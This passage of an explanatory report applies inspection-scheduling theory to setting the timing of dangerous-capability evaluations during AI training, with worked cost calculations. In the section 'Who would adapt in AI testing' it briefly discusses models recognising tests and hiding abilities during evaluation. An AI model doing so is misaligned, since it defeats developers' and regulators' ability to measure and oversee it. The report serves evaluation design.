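Each test then has its own square-root rule. Suppose the hospital adds a $50 test that can reveal 60% of failures and keeps the full $400 inspection for the other 40%. It should run the $50 test about every 0.9 months and the full inspection about every 3.2 months, which would cost roughly $360 a month in total instead of $400. A developer could similarly run an inexpensive automated evaluation on many checkpoints and reserve long sessions with outside experts for a few.

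An AI evaluation can miss an ability in both ways. The model may fail a small set of tasks by chance, and another run would probably correct that. The instructions, tools and time limits may also prevent the model from showing the ability, in which case repeating the same evaluation will miss it again. Suppose a model has the ability and there is a 30% chance that the set-up cannot bring it out. The chance that ten evaluations in a row with the same set-up all miss the ability is then at least 30%. If each evaluation had an independent 30% chance of missing it, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about 6 in a million.

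Ten clean results are therefore weak evidence if they all came from one set-up. A developer with money for more testing should spend it on better tools, different instructions, extra training on the task or a second team with its own methods before shortening the interval between evaluations. To find out whether more runs would help, it can repeat the evaluation on a model known to have the ability. More runs will help if the results vary, but the set-up is at fault if every run misses the ability.

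### False alarms

A false alarm is a positive result from a unit that works. Berrade (2011), in *A two-phase inspection policy with imperfect testing*, gives the example of optical fire detectors, which can respond to ultraviolet and infrared radiation from sources other than fire. In AI, a false alarm could lead a developer to pause a training run or restrict a model because of an ability the model doesn't have.

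If α is the chance of a false alarm and cF its cost, each inspection of a working unit costs c1 + αcF on average. Berrade builds the expected cost in this way. Putting the larger sum into the square-root rule gives

T = √(2(c1 + αcF)/(λc2)) × √((1 − β)/(1 + β)).

False alarms lengthen the best interval between inspections because they raise the average cost of each inspection. In Berrade's numerical examples, an inspection costs 1 and a false alarm costs 50. A false-alarm rate of 10% would therefore raise the average cost of an inspection to 6 and make the best interval about 2.4 times as long as without false alarms.

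Kaio and Osaki studied a stricter case in which any alarm, true or false, ends the unit's service, so a false alarm wastes the rest of its working life. In their example, raising the false-alarm rate from zero to 10% moves the first inspection from 15.1 to 20.0 and shortens the interval between later inspections from 13.4 to 7.7. However, the costs in the same table cannot be right. They fall from 77.5 to 13.7, although each false alarm wastes an average of 50 time units of working life at a cost of 3 per unit, or 150 in all. Charging that full amount at the 10% rate puts the first inspection at 18.7 and later ones 16.2 apart, with an expected cost of 93. False alarms therefore still delay the first inspection, but they move later inspections further apart rather than closer together, as the paper had concluded.

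Levitin, Xing and Huang (2019), in *Cost effective scheduling of imperfect inspections in systems with hidden failures*, applied the same concern to a mission of fixed length, such as a flight. A positive result aborts the mission and starts a rescue, so a false alarm ends a mission that would have succeeded, while a miss can lead to the loss of the whole system. A training run that stops permanently after an alarm has a similar structure.

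Whoever sets the pass mark can reduce missed failures by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Suppose a false alarm costs the hospital $8,000. A lenient setting misses half of failures and gives 1% false alarms, while a strict one misses 10% and gives 10% false alarms. The best inspection interval is 1.3 months for the lenient setting and 3.1 months for the strict one, but the total costs are almost equal, at $759 and $766 a month. A developer should therefore choose the evaluation interval and the score that triggers a response together.

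*The Critical Horizon* (2026) develops related theory for AI reasoning. It models a multi-step process in which an external evaluator checks the state at chosen steps before the final outcome, and an extension allows for false positives and false negatives. These inspections check progress on a task, such as whether a partial answer is still valid, and do not measure which dangerous abilities a model has.

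### Late results and interrupted service

If results arrive after a turnaround time d, every detection delay grows by d. The cost per month becomes

c1/T + λc2(T/2 + d).

The added term, λc2d, does not contain T, so the best interval stays the same and no choice of interval removes the extra loss. If the hospital waits half a month for a laboratory to analyze each fuel sample, the wait adds $100 a month. Halving the inspection interval from two months to one would save $100 a month by finding failures sooner, but would add $200 a month in inspection costs. With inspections every two months, the hospital should be willing to pay up to $200 more per inspection for immediate results.

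Kaio and Osaki also allowed for checking time. With a constant hazard, their formula lengthens the interval by a factor of e^(λd/2), an increase of 0.5% for the generator's hazard and a half-month wait.

Turnaround time matters much more to an owner who sets a limit on the delay itself. With accurate tests, the longest possible delay is T + d. If a developer wants to learn of any threshold crossing within 30 days and its evaluations take 20 days, it has to start one every 10 days, three times as often as with instant results. If evaluations take more than 30 days, no schedule can meet the limit.

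The interval does change if the system has to stop during the test. Adachi and Nishida (1983), in *An Optimum Inspection Policy for a One-Unit System with Preventive Maintenance*, looked for the schedule that keeps such a system available for the largest share of the time. For a constant hazard and a mean inspection time m, the best interval solves

e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λm.

This is the equation for accurate, instant inspections with m in place of c1/c2, so the best interval is approximately √(2m/λ). If an inspection takes the hospital's generator out of service for a day, inspecting every 1.8 months gives the highest availability. Adding the $400 fee to the $333 expected loss from a day without backup lengthens the interval to 2.7 months.

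A developer can test a copy of a checkpoint while training continues. Some developers may still prefer to pause training until the results arrive, so that it cannot push the model further past a threshold. Each evaluation then leaves the processors idle for d days, which gives the developer a reason to evaluate less often when evaluations are slow.

### Tests that cause failures

Some tests damage what they test. Suppose each inspection of the generator has a 1% chance of breaking it, and the damage stays hidden until the next inspection. More frequent inspections then break the generator more often, but each break stays hidden for less time. These effects cancel out, so the expected loss from hidden damage is 1% of c2, or $100 a month, at any interval. Only the repair bill affects the schedule. At $3,000 per repair, it adds an expected $30 to each inspection, which lengthens the interval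 by less than 4%.

Wear from testing is harder to handle because it accumulates. *Optimal Inspection Schedules for Failure Detection* (1979) models a unit whose failure rate rises with each test, and gives algorithms to find the best test times when the lifetime is uniform or exponential. A higher failure rate is a reason to test more often, but more testing raises the rate further.

A test can also cause immediate harm, for example by shutting down a reactor by mistake. For the main steam isolation valves at one plant, the NRC weighed this risk against the benefit of finding failures, using test intervals from one week to six months. Risk was lowest with a test about every two months, and slightly longer intervals were almost as good. Engineers had already recommended testing every three months on judgment alone, and the NRC considered this consistent with the calculation. The NRC's *Quantitative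 Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (1992) is about choices of this kind.

Testing a copy of a model causes no wear to the original. But an evaluation that gives an AI agent working tools can harm people outside the test, and some evaluations have done so. This expected harm belongs in c1, the cost of each evaluation. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 million incident adds $5,000 to c1.

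### Inspection games

Inspection games are game-theory models in which the inspected party, unlike a generator, can time a violation to avoid detection. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a simple version where an individual chooses whether to break a rule and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. The individual gains 2 by breaking the rule without being inspected, loses 1 by breaking it when inspected, and gets 0 by obeying. The inspector gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 2 by missing one, and loses 1 by inspecting someone who obeyed.

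No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always comes, the individual obeys and the inspections are wasted, but if the inspector never comes, the individual breaks the rule. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The inspector comes with probability 2/3, which makes the expected payoff from breaking the rule 0, and the individual breaks it with probability 1/4.

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) extended the problem over time. An inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer series of periods or events, such as seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. In a case with two periods and one inspection, a violator gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught. If the violator knows which period the inspector has chosen, they can violate in the other and succeed every time.

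von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a formula for the best random strategy, and here it puts the inspection in the first period with probability 1/3. A violator who acts at once succeeds with probability 2/3 and is caught with probability 1/3, for an average gain of 1/3. One who waits can act freely if the inspector has already used the inspection, which also has probability 1/3, and otherwise obeys. The average gain is again 1/3, so unpredictability has removed two thirds of the violator's profit without a single extra inspection. The first period gets less than half of the probability because an unused inspection still deters a violation in the second.

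von Stengel also allowed for repeated violations of different value, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material for a bomb. Under reasonable assumptions about the payoffs, the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so the inspector can follow it without knowing.

An inspector can announce the probabilities behind a random schedule without revealing the inspection dates. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call this leadership in *Inspection Games*. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who commits to the random schedule in advance does better than one who doesn't, because the other side then obeys while any inspections remain.

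Field evidence supports the theory. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports a randomized trial in Chile, where selling hake is illegal each September while the fish reproduces. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others at random, and undercover shoppers then tried to buy the fish. Predictable visits did little because vendors hid the hake, or kept it on ice and claimed it was caught in August, before the ban. More frequent visits backfired because they helped vendors learn the routine faster. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) found that vendors adopted these tricks in an order consistent with a model of learning.

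The effect is smaller where inspections are already partly unpredictable. US nursing homes receive an unannounced inspection about once a year, and 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that homes reduced their effort after an inspection and raised it as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. In the paper's model, the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. Making the timing fully unpredictable would save 10% more, the same gain as increasing the number of inspections by 10%, but regulators would have 2.7% less information about the homes in an average week.

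*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) finds that fixed inspection dates are best when the inspector mainly wants information, and random dates are best when the main aim is to make the inspected firm put in effort. When both matter, the best policy is to wait a set period after each inspection and then inspect at a random time.

### Who would adapt in AI testing

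When a developer tests its own model to learn what the model can do, regular dates are best, as they are for the hospital.

An outside evaluator or regulator is in a different position, because a developer that knows the date of an external evaluation could postpone a risky training stage until afterwards or adjust the model to a familiar set of tasks. To counter this, the evaluator could wait until the developer has saved checkpoints and then choose at random which ones to test. The developer would not know in advance which checkpoints would be tested, and training would not be interrupted, but failures would take longer to detect.

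The model itself could also adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Random timing does not stop a model from hiding an ability whenever it recognizes a test, because the model is reacting to the test's content rather than its date. In the terms used above, the test has lost coverage, and repeating it more often will not help.

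A developer would have to vary the evaluation, for instance by making it resemble ordinary use or bringing in new testers. Jin and Lee's *A Tale of Repetition*, a study of restaurant inspections in Florida, found that inspectors new to a restaurant tended to report 27% more violations than returning ones. This was partly because restaurants had adjusted to the habits of inspectors they knew and partly because inspectors look harder on a first visit.

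Chile's fish vendors learned from each visit, whereas a model in training learns nothing from an evaluation of a copy that the developer then deletes. But if the developer trains on the results, or if records of the tests end up in later training data, frequent testing could teach the model to recognize evaluations.

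## Theory: setting the next inspection by the last reading

The schedules above treat a unit as either working or failed, so a clean inspection doesn't show how close the unit is to failing. But many units show signs of deterioration before they fail. The crack in the fuel pipe at V.C. Summer probably got worse over several months of test runs, and a mechanic who had measured it early could have estimated how many running hours were left. Condition-based inspection uses such measurements to schedule the next inspection.

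### Defects that come before failures

The delay-time model divides a failure into two stages. First a defect appears that an inspection could detect, such as unusual noise, heat or vibration. The unit keeps working for a while and then fails. The delay time is the warning period between the defect's appearance and the failure, unlike the detection delay, which comes after the failure. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* reports that Christer proposed the idea in 1976 for building maintenance, and that Christer and Waller first applied it to industry in 1984.

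The length of the warning depends on who is looking as well as on the part. In Wang's example, a car's exhaust drops because its bracket has corroded. The driver gets almost no warning, because drivers don't look underneath, but a mechanic could have seen the corrosion weeks or months earlier. If loose bolts are the cause instead, the driver may feel the vibration for days beforehand.

Suppose defects appear in a large plant at a rate of λ per day, and an inspection every T days finds and removes all of them. Let G(t) be the probability that a defect turns into a failure within t days. A defect that appears t days before the next inspection causes a failure first with probability G(t), so the expected number of failures between inspections is

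λ ∫ G(t) dt,

with the integral running from 0 to T. Multiplying this by the downtime per failure, adding the downtime for one inspection and dividing by the length of the cycle gives the average downtime per day.

Wang gives the example of a plant with two new defects a day and an average delay time of 33 days. Each failure or inspection stops the plant for 30 minutes, and an inspection has a 70% chance of finding any given defect. With no inspections, the plant would lose an hour a day. Wang concludes that weekly inspections are best, but the chapter's formulas give 14.2 minutes of downtime a day for a seven-day interval and 13.4 for a five-day one. The difference is small, as it usually is near a minimum.

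The square-root rule applies here too. Over a short interval, G(t) is about g₀t, where g₀ is the chance per day that a new defect causes a failure almost at once. If the inspections find every defect, the best interval is roughly √(2ds/(λg₀df)), where ds is the downtime for an inspection and df the downtime for a failure. For Wang's plant, this gives 5.8 days. Defects that give little warning therefore matter most. If every defect gave at least 20 days' warning, accurate inspections every 20 days would prevent all failures.

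Wang distinguishes the delay-time model from the model of Barlow, Hunter and Proschan. In the delay-time model, a failure stops the machine and its operators notice immediately, so inspections are useful only for catching defects before they cause a failure. The older model suits equipment with hidden failures, such as fire extinguishers. A training run could combine the two, with an early sign that tests can detect, followed by a threshold crossing that nobody notices. An evaluation too late to give warning would still be worth running, because it would end the delay in detecting the crossing.

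### The P–F interval

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978) divides scheduled maintenance into four kinds of task: inspecting an item for signs of a coming failure, reworking it before it reaches a set age, discarding it before a set age, and inspecting it for a failure that has already happened unnoticed. For the first kind, planners use the P–F interval, the time from when an inspection could detect a potential failure (P) to when the item stops doing its job (F).

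Inspections have to be closer together than the P–F interval, or a defect could become detectable and cause a failure between two of them. The usual rule is to inspect at half the interval. Suppose a crack takes 60 days to grow from detectable to dangerous. With inspections every 30 days, mechanics have at least 30 days to repair it, even if it becomes detectable just after an inspection. With inspections every 55 days, they might have only five. Any wait for the results also shortens the time left for the repair.

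Under this rule, the speed of decline determines how close together inspections must be to work, regardless of the part's age or how often such parts fail. A crack that takes 60 days to grow gives the same warning in a new pipe as in an old one. If a type of pump fails only once in 20 years but gives 60 days' warning, an owner who inspects it once a year because it is so reliable will catch only about one failure in six. The failure rate helps to decide whether inspections are worth their cost. Age is often a poor guide, since airline research in the 1970s found that most complex equipment has no age at which failures become sharply more common.

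Wang objects that the P–F interval is treated as a constant, while real delay times vary. This variation makes the half-interval rule less reliable. If every defect gave exactly 33 days' warning, accurate inspections every 16.5 days would catch them all. If delay times averaged 33 days but followed the exponential distribution in Wang's example, 21% of defects would cause a failure before the next inspection. Careful planners therefore use half the shortest likely P–F interval.

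Inspections can also miss defects. Reliabilityweb's *RCM* describes a US Navy formula for the number of inspections, n, that should fit into the P–F interval:

n = ln(P)/ln(1 − θ),

where θ is the chance that one inspection detects the defect and P is the acceptable chance that all of them miss it. In the article's example, 12 hidden bolts hold a structure together, and it may collapse if four come apart. The P–F interval is two years, an inspector has a 90% chance of noticing a loose bolt, and the owner accepts a 1-in-100,000 chance of missing the problem. The formula gives five inspections, or one every 0.4 years. The half-interval rule would give one a year, with a 1% chance that both inspections miss the loose bolts.

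The formula assumes that misses are independent, which would be wrong if a panel covered the first bolt to loosen.

### Symptoms that come after the failure

Some signs appear too late to prevent the failure. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* (1980) models a system that fails at a random time and shows its first symptoms after a further random delay. The owner discovers the failure from the symptoms or from an earlier inspection, and losses build up until then. For some failure distributions, an iterative calculation gives the schedule with the lowest expected cost. Aral (2007), in *Scheduling Screening Inspections for Replaceable and Non-Replaceable Systems*, gives disease as an example, since screening can find some illnesses before the patient feels anything, when treatment is more likely to succeed.

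Symptoms of this kind make inspections less valuable, because the failure will eventually become visible without one. Suppose the hospital generator from the earlier sections starts to leak visibly an average of three months after it breaks down, with a constant hazard. The best inspection interval rises from two months to about 2.7, and the total cost falls from $400 a month to about $353. If leaks appeared after less than 1.4 months on average, never inspecting would be cheapest.

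A developer might treat reports of misuse as symptoms of a threshold crossing. Such reports could shorten the detection delay, but they would arrive after harm had begun. A warning sign before the crossing is more useful because it gives the developer time to prepare safeguards.

### Models of gradual decline

The delay-time model represents only whether a defect is present. If an inspector can measure how severe the defect is, a degradation process can describe the partly random change in that measurement over time. The system fails when the measurement crosses a threshold.

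Engineers often use a gamma process or a Wiener process. In a gamma process, every change is in the same direction, which suits cracks and corrosion because they don't heal. In a Wiener process, also called Brownian motion with drift, the measurement moves at a steady average rate but can go up or down. The change over t days has a normal distribution with mean μt and standard deviation σ√t. A Wiener process suits AI test scores better, because they often fall slightly from one checkpoint to the next even if the long-term trend is upward.

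Castro and Landesa (2024), in *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times*, use a gamma process for a system in which several defects appear at random and speed up each other's growth. They set the next gap by a formula:

gap = T × kⁿ × (1 − w/M).

Here T is the time between inspections for a system with no defects, n is the number of defects, k is a number below 1, w is the size of the worst defect, and M is the size at which the owner replaces the system as a precaution. In the paper's main example, the system fails when a defect reaches size 8, and the best policy has T = 6.6 and M = 6.1, with k fixed at 0.95. If an inspection finds one defect of size 3, the next inspection comes 3.2 time units later. If the defect has size 5, the next inspection comes about 1.2 time units later.

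The formula would reduce the interval between inspections to zero as the defect approached M, so Castro and Landesa also set a minimum interval of 1 to allow time to prepare each inspection. *Optimizing inspection and maintenance decisions* uses a simpler method, dividing the measurements into bands that each have their own inspection interval.

Another approach is to limit the risk directly. After each reading, the owner calculates the chance that the system will cross the threshold within t days and picks the longest t that keeps this chance below a limit. *Evaluating Economic Performance and Robustness of Maintenance Strategies for Degrading Systems* compares this kind of policy, which it calls quantile-based, with periodic inspection. The comparison covers both the average cost and how much the cost varies from one replacement to the next.

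### A worked example

For a Wiener process that is a distance a below the threshold, there is an exact formula for the probability of reaching the threshold within t days:

P(t) = Φ((μt − a)/(σ√t)) + e^(2μa/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + a)/(σ√t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the chance that the score is above the threshold on day t. The second is the chance that it crossed the threshold earlier and has since fallen back.

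Suppose a developer tracks a test score that rises by an average of 0.5 points a day, with random variation of 1 point per square-root day. The latest reading is 10 points below the threshold. Over nine days, the first term is 3.3% and the second is 1.5%, so the probability of crossing the threshold is 4.8%. If the limit is 5%, the next test should come about nine days after the latest reading. The table gives the longest gap allowed after other readings.

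| Points below the threshold | Average time to reach it | Longest gap with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 days | 23 days |
| 10 | 20 days | 9.1 days |
| 5 | 10 days | 3.3 days |
| 2 | 4 days | 0.7 days |

Halving the distance to the threshold cuts the gap between tests by more than half because random variation matters more over short distances. Waiting half the average time to reach the threshold before testing again would be too long for most of these readings. The chance of crossing before the next test would be 8% from 10 points below and 19% from 5 points below.

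The limit also applies to each gap separately, so a developer that accepts a 5% risk in each of four consecutive gaps accepts a total risk of up to about 19%.

Choosing the right gap requires knowing the drift. If the score actually rises by one point a day, the longest gap from 10 points below is 5.7 days instead of 9.1. A developer can estimate the drift from earlier readings in the same run, but the estimate may not hold once a new training stage begins. *A dynamic inspection and replacement policy for systems subject to degradation* (2026) models degradation as a Wiener process with regular shocks, each of which raises it by a random amount. A new training stage could raise a model's score in the same way, so a developer should take a reading soon after the stage starts, whatever the last reading was.

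The formula also assumes that the reading is exact. A score near 50% on a test with 625 independent tasks has a standard error of 2 points, which shortens the longest allowed gap to about 7.7 days when the score is 10 points below the threshold. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points, so there is about a 2% chance that the model's true score is already over the threshold. That is almost half of the 5% limit before any time has passed. A larger test can therefore save money by allowing longer gaps.

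### How much adaptation saves

*Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) calculates the savings for a steel frame of the kind that supports offshore wind turbines. Fatigue cracks can develop at 22 places in the frame. Launching an inspection campaign costs 1 unit, checking each place costs 0.1, repairing one costs 0.3 and losing the structure costs 3,000.

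The best initial plan was to inspect nine places every seven years, with an extra campaign whenever the estimated annual chance of collapse exceeded a limit. Its expected lifetime cost was 20.1, of which 13.0 came from the risk of collapse. In Bismut and Straub's simulated case, the first campaign found no damage. They updated the model with this result and calculated the best plan for the remaining years, which had a nine-year interval and a less strict limit for extra campaigns. The expected cost from then on was 15.9 under the new plan, compared with 16.9 under the old one.

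The saving was therefore 6%, mostly from fewer inspections and repairs, with little added risk. This figure is uncertain because the statistical approximation behind these estimates had a standard error of about 5% for the original plan. It also covers only one revision, made after one clean result. If the model is right, revising the plan can't increase the expected cost, since the owner can always keep the old plan.

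Adaptive schedules are not always better than fixed ones. *Flexible Inspection Approach for Maintenance Planning in Multi-Component Systems* (2026) found that non-periodic inspections did better than periodic ones in most of its simulated scenarios, but worse under some conditions. Castro and Landesa also note that periodic inspections are easier to carry out. A developer that has to book outside experts months ahead may prefer fixed dates for the same reason.

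### Cheap tests that trigger full evaluations

An owner can use the results of a cheap test to decide when to run an expensive one, instead of running the two on separate schedules. Cancer screening often works this way. Aral lists American Cancer Society guidelines for colorectal cancer that offered a choice between a stool test every year and a colonoscopy every ten years. Doctors follow up a positive stool test with a colonoscopy.

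*An adaptive maintenance policy for degrading units* (Esposito, Piscopo and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar policy for machines. The owner first does an imperfect inspection and uses the result to help decide whether a perfect inspection is worth doing. In two comparisons, the adaptive policy did better than the classical rule of replacing a unit when its measured degradation passes a fixed limit. Which inspections were worthwhile depended on their costs and on how the unit degraded.

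A developer could run an automated test on a checkpoint every day and begin a full evaluation when the score reached an alert level. The alert level has to be low enough to leave time for the full evaluation. Suppose the score behaves as in the worked example and a full evaluation takes eight days. If one day's score is just below the alert level, the developer may wait a day for the next test and eight more for the results. The alert level should be 10 points below the threshold to keep the chance of a crossing in those nine days below 5%. If a full evaluation took two days, 5 points would be enough.

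Besides shortening the detection delay, a faster evaluation therefore lets the developer set the alert level closer to the threshold and pay for fewer full evaluations that find nothing. If the alert level were 10 points below the threshold, the model would still take an average of 20 days after the alert to cross the threshold, so the first full evaluation would usually find nothing. The developer would then use the latest daily scores to decide when to start another.

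When the score is close to the threshold, an evaluation may take too long to give a warning in time. If the score is 5 points below the threshold and a full evaluation takes eight days, there is a 47% chance that the model will cross the threshold before the results arrive. The developer would then have to pause training during the evaluation or introduce safeguards without waiting for the results. This corresponds to Castro and Landesa's precautionary replacement before the system fails.

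### Requirements for an early indicator

The method needs a measure that changes before the dangerous ability appears. The warning has to last longer than the sum of the gap between cheap tests, the turnaround time of the full evaluation and the time needed to put safeguards in place. Only tests of successive checkpoints can show whether AI abilities give that much warning, and the answer may depend on the test. A test that records only whether a model completed a whole task might show no change until the model can finish the task, whereas one that scores each step might show progress much earlier.

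The developer also needs to know how the indicator relates to the ability. It can find out by running both tests on saved checkpoints of earlier models and recording the indicator score at which the full evaluation first found the ability. Suppose those scores were 58, 65 and 71 for three earlier models. A cautious developer would set the indicator threshold for the next model no higher than 58, and three cases are too few to rule out the ability appearing at 50. Pretraining loss is a convenient indicator because developers already record it throughout pretraining, but it is useful only if they know which abilities appear at which loss.

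A relationship that held for earlier models may also not hold for newer ones. Training on tasks that resemble the indicator test could raise the score without adding the dangerous ability, which would lead to unnecessary full evaluations. It would be more serious if training on new data added the dangerous ability without changing the score, because the score would then stay below the alert level and no full evaluation would follow.

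As a safeguard, a developer can also run full evaluations on a fixed schedule, whatever the indicator shows. These only need to be frequent enough to catch the crossings that come without warning. If a quarter of crossings came without warning, the backup evaluations could be twice as far apart as they would be with no indicator. If every crossing did, the indicator would be useless and the developer would need the original schedule.

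## Calculation: an evaluation schedule for a 90-day training run

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run and believes there is a 10% chance that the model will cross a capability threshold before the run ends. The inspection formulas can turn that belief into an evaluation schedule. The schedule here is an illustration based on assumed numbers, not on any developer's practice or a published study.

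With a constant hazard, a 10% chance over 90 days means that λ is about 0.00117 a day. Let the cost of one evaluation be the unit of money, so that c1 = 1, and suppose that each day of an undetected crossing costs as much as 20 evaluations, so that c2 = 20. The square-root rule gives

T = √(2/(0.00117 × 20)) ≈ 9.2 days.

Ten evaluations, nine days apart, fit the run almost exactly. The expected cost is 18.6 units, about half from evaluations and half from delay. A single evaluation on day 90 would have an expected cost of 92.6 units, because a crossing would go undetected for 46 days on average.

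The delay cost is the least certain of these numbers. The table shows the effect of making it ten times lower or higher.

| Delay cost per day | Best interval | Evaluations in 90 days | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 days | 3 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 9.2 days | 10 | 18.6 |
| 200 | 2.9 days | 31 | 58.5 |

A developer that cannot choose between these rows should use the middle one, because its estimate of the delay cost will then be off by at most a factor of ten, rather than a hundred.

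The chance of a crossing affects the best interval in the same way. The best interval is 30 days at a 1% chance and 3.6 days at a 50% chance.

### What evaluations cost

Automated evaluations vary widely in price. The expensive ones test agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that running a recent frontier model once through a software-engineering benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the cost of 242 agent runs at about $46,000, or $190 each.

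Harder tasks cost more to evaluate. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that one pass through PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Running it eight times to see how much the results vary would cost more than $75,000. According to The Decoder, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, allowed up to $10,000 per run when it tested how well agents could speed up the training of a small language model.

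Evaluations that involve people cost much more. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks related to making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had AI models. One of the organizers, writing for METR (2026), put the cost at $1.9 million and said the trial took a team of four more than a year.

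Even then, the estimate was imprecise. Only 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed all three core tasks, and the results were compatible with AI doing anything from moderately reducing success to more than doubling it.

The developer has to put the delay cost in dollars to compare it with these prices. Suppose each day of an undetected crossing brings a 1-in-10,000 chance of an incident costing $2 billion. The expected loss is then $200,000 a day. PaperBench and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, show what evaluations of similar size would cost, though neither tests for dangerous abilities.

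| Evaluation | Cost | Delay cost per day, in evaluations | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agent benchmark run | $190 | 1,050 | 1.3 days |
| Most expensive GAIA run | $2,829 | 71 | 4.9 days |
| PaperBench, one pass | $9,500 | 21 | 9 days |
| PaperBench, eight passes | $76,000 | 2.6 | 25 days |
| Laboratory trial with people | $1.9 million | 0.1 | 127 days |

A ratio of 20 is therefore realistic for one pass through a demanding automated suite. A ratio of 200 or more fits a small automated test, and a ratio of 2 fits a suite that the developer repeats many times or runs across several kinds of danger. A laboratory trial doesn't belong in the schedule of a single run. METR's post instead proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps twice a year, each covering several models. Most of the cost is fixed once the organizers have recruited participants, so adding another model is comparatively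 easy.

These prices leave out the staff who run the tests and read the results, and some of the cost of building the tasks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new reasoning models might cost millions of dollars a year. Running a $50,000 evaluation every nine days would cost about $2 million a year.

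Developers can afford this. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so ten passes through PaperBench would add 0.1% to 0.2%. For small models, however, evaluating many checkpoints can cost more than pretraining.

Pausing the run makes evaluation expensive. If a 90-day run costs $90 million, each idle day wastes about $1 million. A one-day pause would make a $10,000 evaluation about 100 times as expensive and lengthen the best interval between evaluations from nine days to 93, longer than the run itself. At a delay cost of $200,000 a day, a developer should test copies of the model while training continues.

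Cheaper tests could also shorten the interval. Hugging Face describes a method that keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, which reduces the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking of agents. In the example, that would shorten the best interval to 4.9 to 6.5 days. But a test that ranks agents correctly may be worse at showing whether an agent has crossed a threshold, particularly if the hardest tasks were discarded.

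### A rising hazard and changes of stage

Suppose the overall chance of a crossing is still 10%, but the hazard rises in proportion to time. Keller's formula then gives a gap between evaluations of about 20 days at day 10, 9 days at day 45 and 6.5 days at day 90. The resulting schedule has nine evaluations, on about days 21, 33, 43, 52, 61, 69, 76, 83 and 90.

This schedule costs 17.1 units, compared with 18.4 for evenly spaced evaluations, a saving of 7%. If the hazard is constant, the same dates cost 20.4 units instead of 18.6, or 10% more. Before moving evaluations to the end of the run, a developer should therefore have some evidence that the hazard rises.

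Knowing about sudden jumps is worth more. Suppose half of the 10% is spread evenly over the run and the other half falls on two changes of training stage, on days 60 and 80. The developer should evaluate just after each change and spread the other evaluations over the rest of the run. Eight evaluations, on days 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 70, 80 and 90, cost 13.4 units. Ten evenly spaced evaluations cost 16.2, even though two of them come soon after the changes.

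An extra evaluation after a change of stage is worth running if the probability of a crossing at that moment, times the delay cost, times the time until the next evaluation, exceeds 1. If the next evaluation is five days away, the probability only has to exceed 1%.

### Missed crossings

If each evaluation has an independent 50% chance of missing a crossing, the best interval falls from 9.2 days to 5.3. About 6% of crossings would still be undetected when the run ended, mostly those in the last few days. If instead the evaluation can't detect half of the crossings however often it is run, the best interval rises from 9.2 days to 13.

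Spending less on each evaluation can cause successive evaluations to miss the same capability. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how agents' results changed with the token limit on each task. About 8% of the tasks in one of AISI's cybersecurity suites were solved only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the limit reached at least 30 million.

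Suppose a short test, with a low token limit, costs a tenth as much as the full evaluation but misses a quarter of crossings however often it is run. Running only the short test, every 3.3 days, would cost about 28 units, mainly because the crossings it misses would stay hidden until the run ends. Running only the full evaluation would cost 18.6 units. The lowest-cost plan, at about 14 units, is to run the short test every 3.3 days and the full evaluation every 18 days.

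### Caps and turnaround times

Some developers may prefer to limit the probability of an undetected crossing. Keeping it at 0.1% on average requires an evaluation every 1.7 days. Keeping it below 0.1% at every moment requires one every 0.85 days, or about 105 over the run. The square-root rule would give that schedule only if a day of delay cost as much as 2,340 evaluations.

The stricter cap also leaves almost no time for analysis. Even if the developer tested continuously, it would need the results of each evaluation within about 20 hours of taking the checkpoint.

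Waiting for results can add more expected loss than the gaps between evaluations. A five-day turnaround adds 0.1 × 5 × 20 = 10 units, compared with 9 from the gaps.

Many evaluations take longer than that. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most full evaluations. That period covers designing, debugging, running and analyzing the tests, and some of this work could be done before the checkpoint exists. If all of it were done afterwards, the four-week wait would add 56 units, three times the cost of the original schedule.

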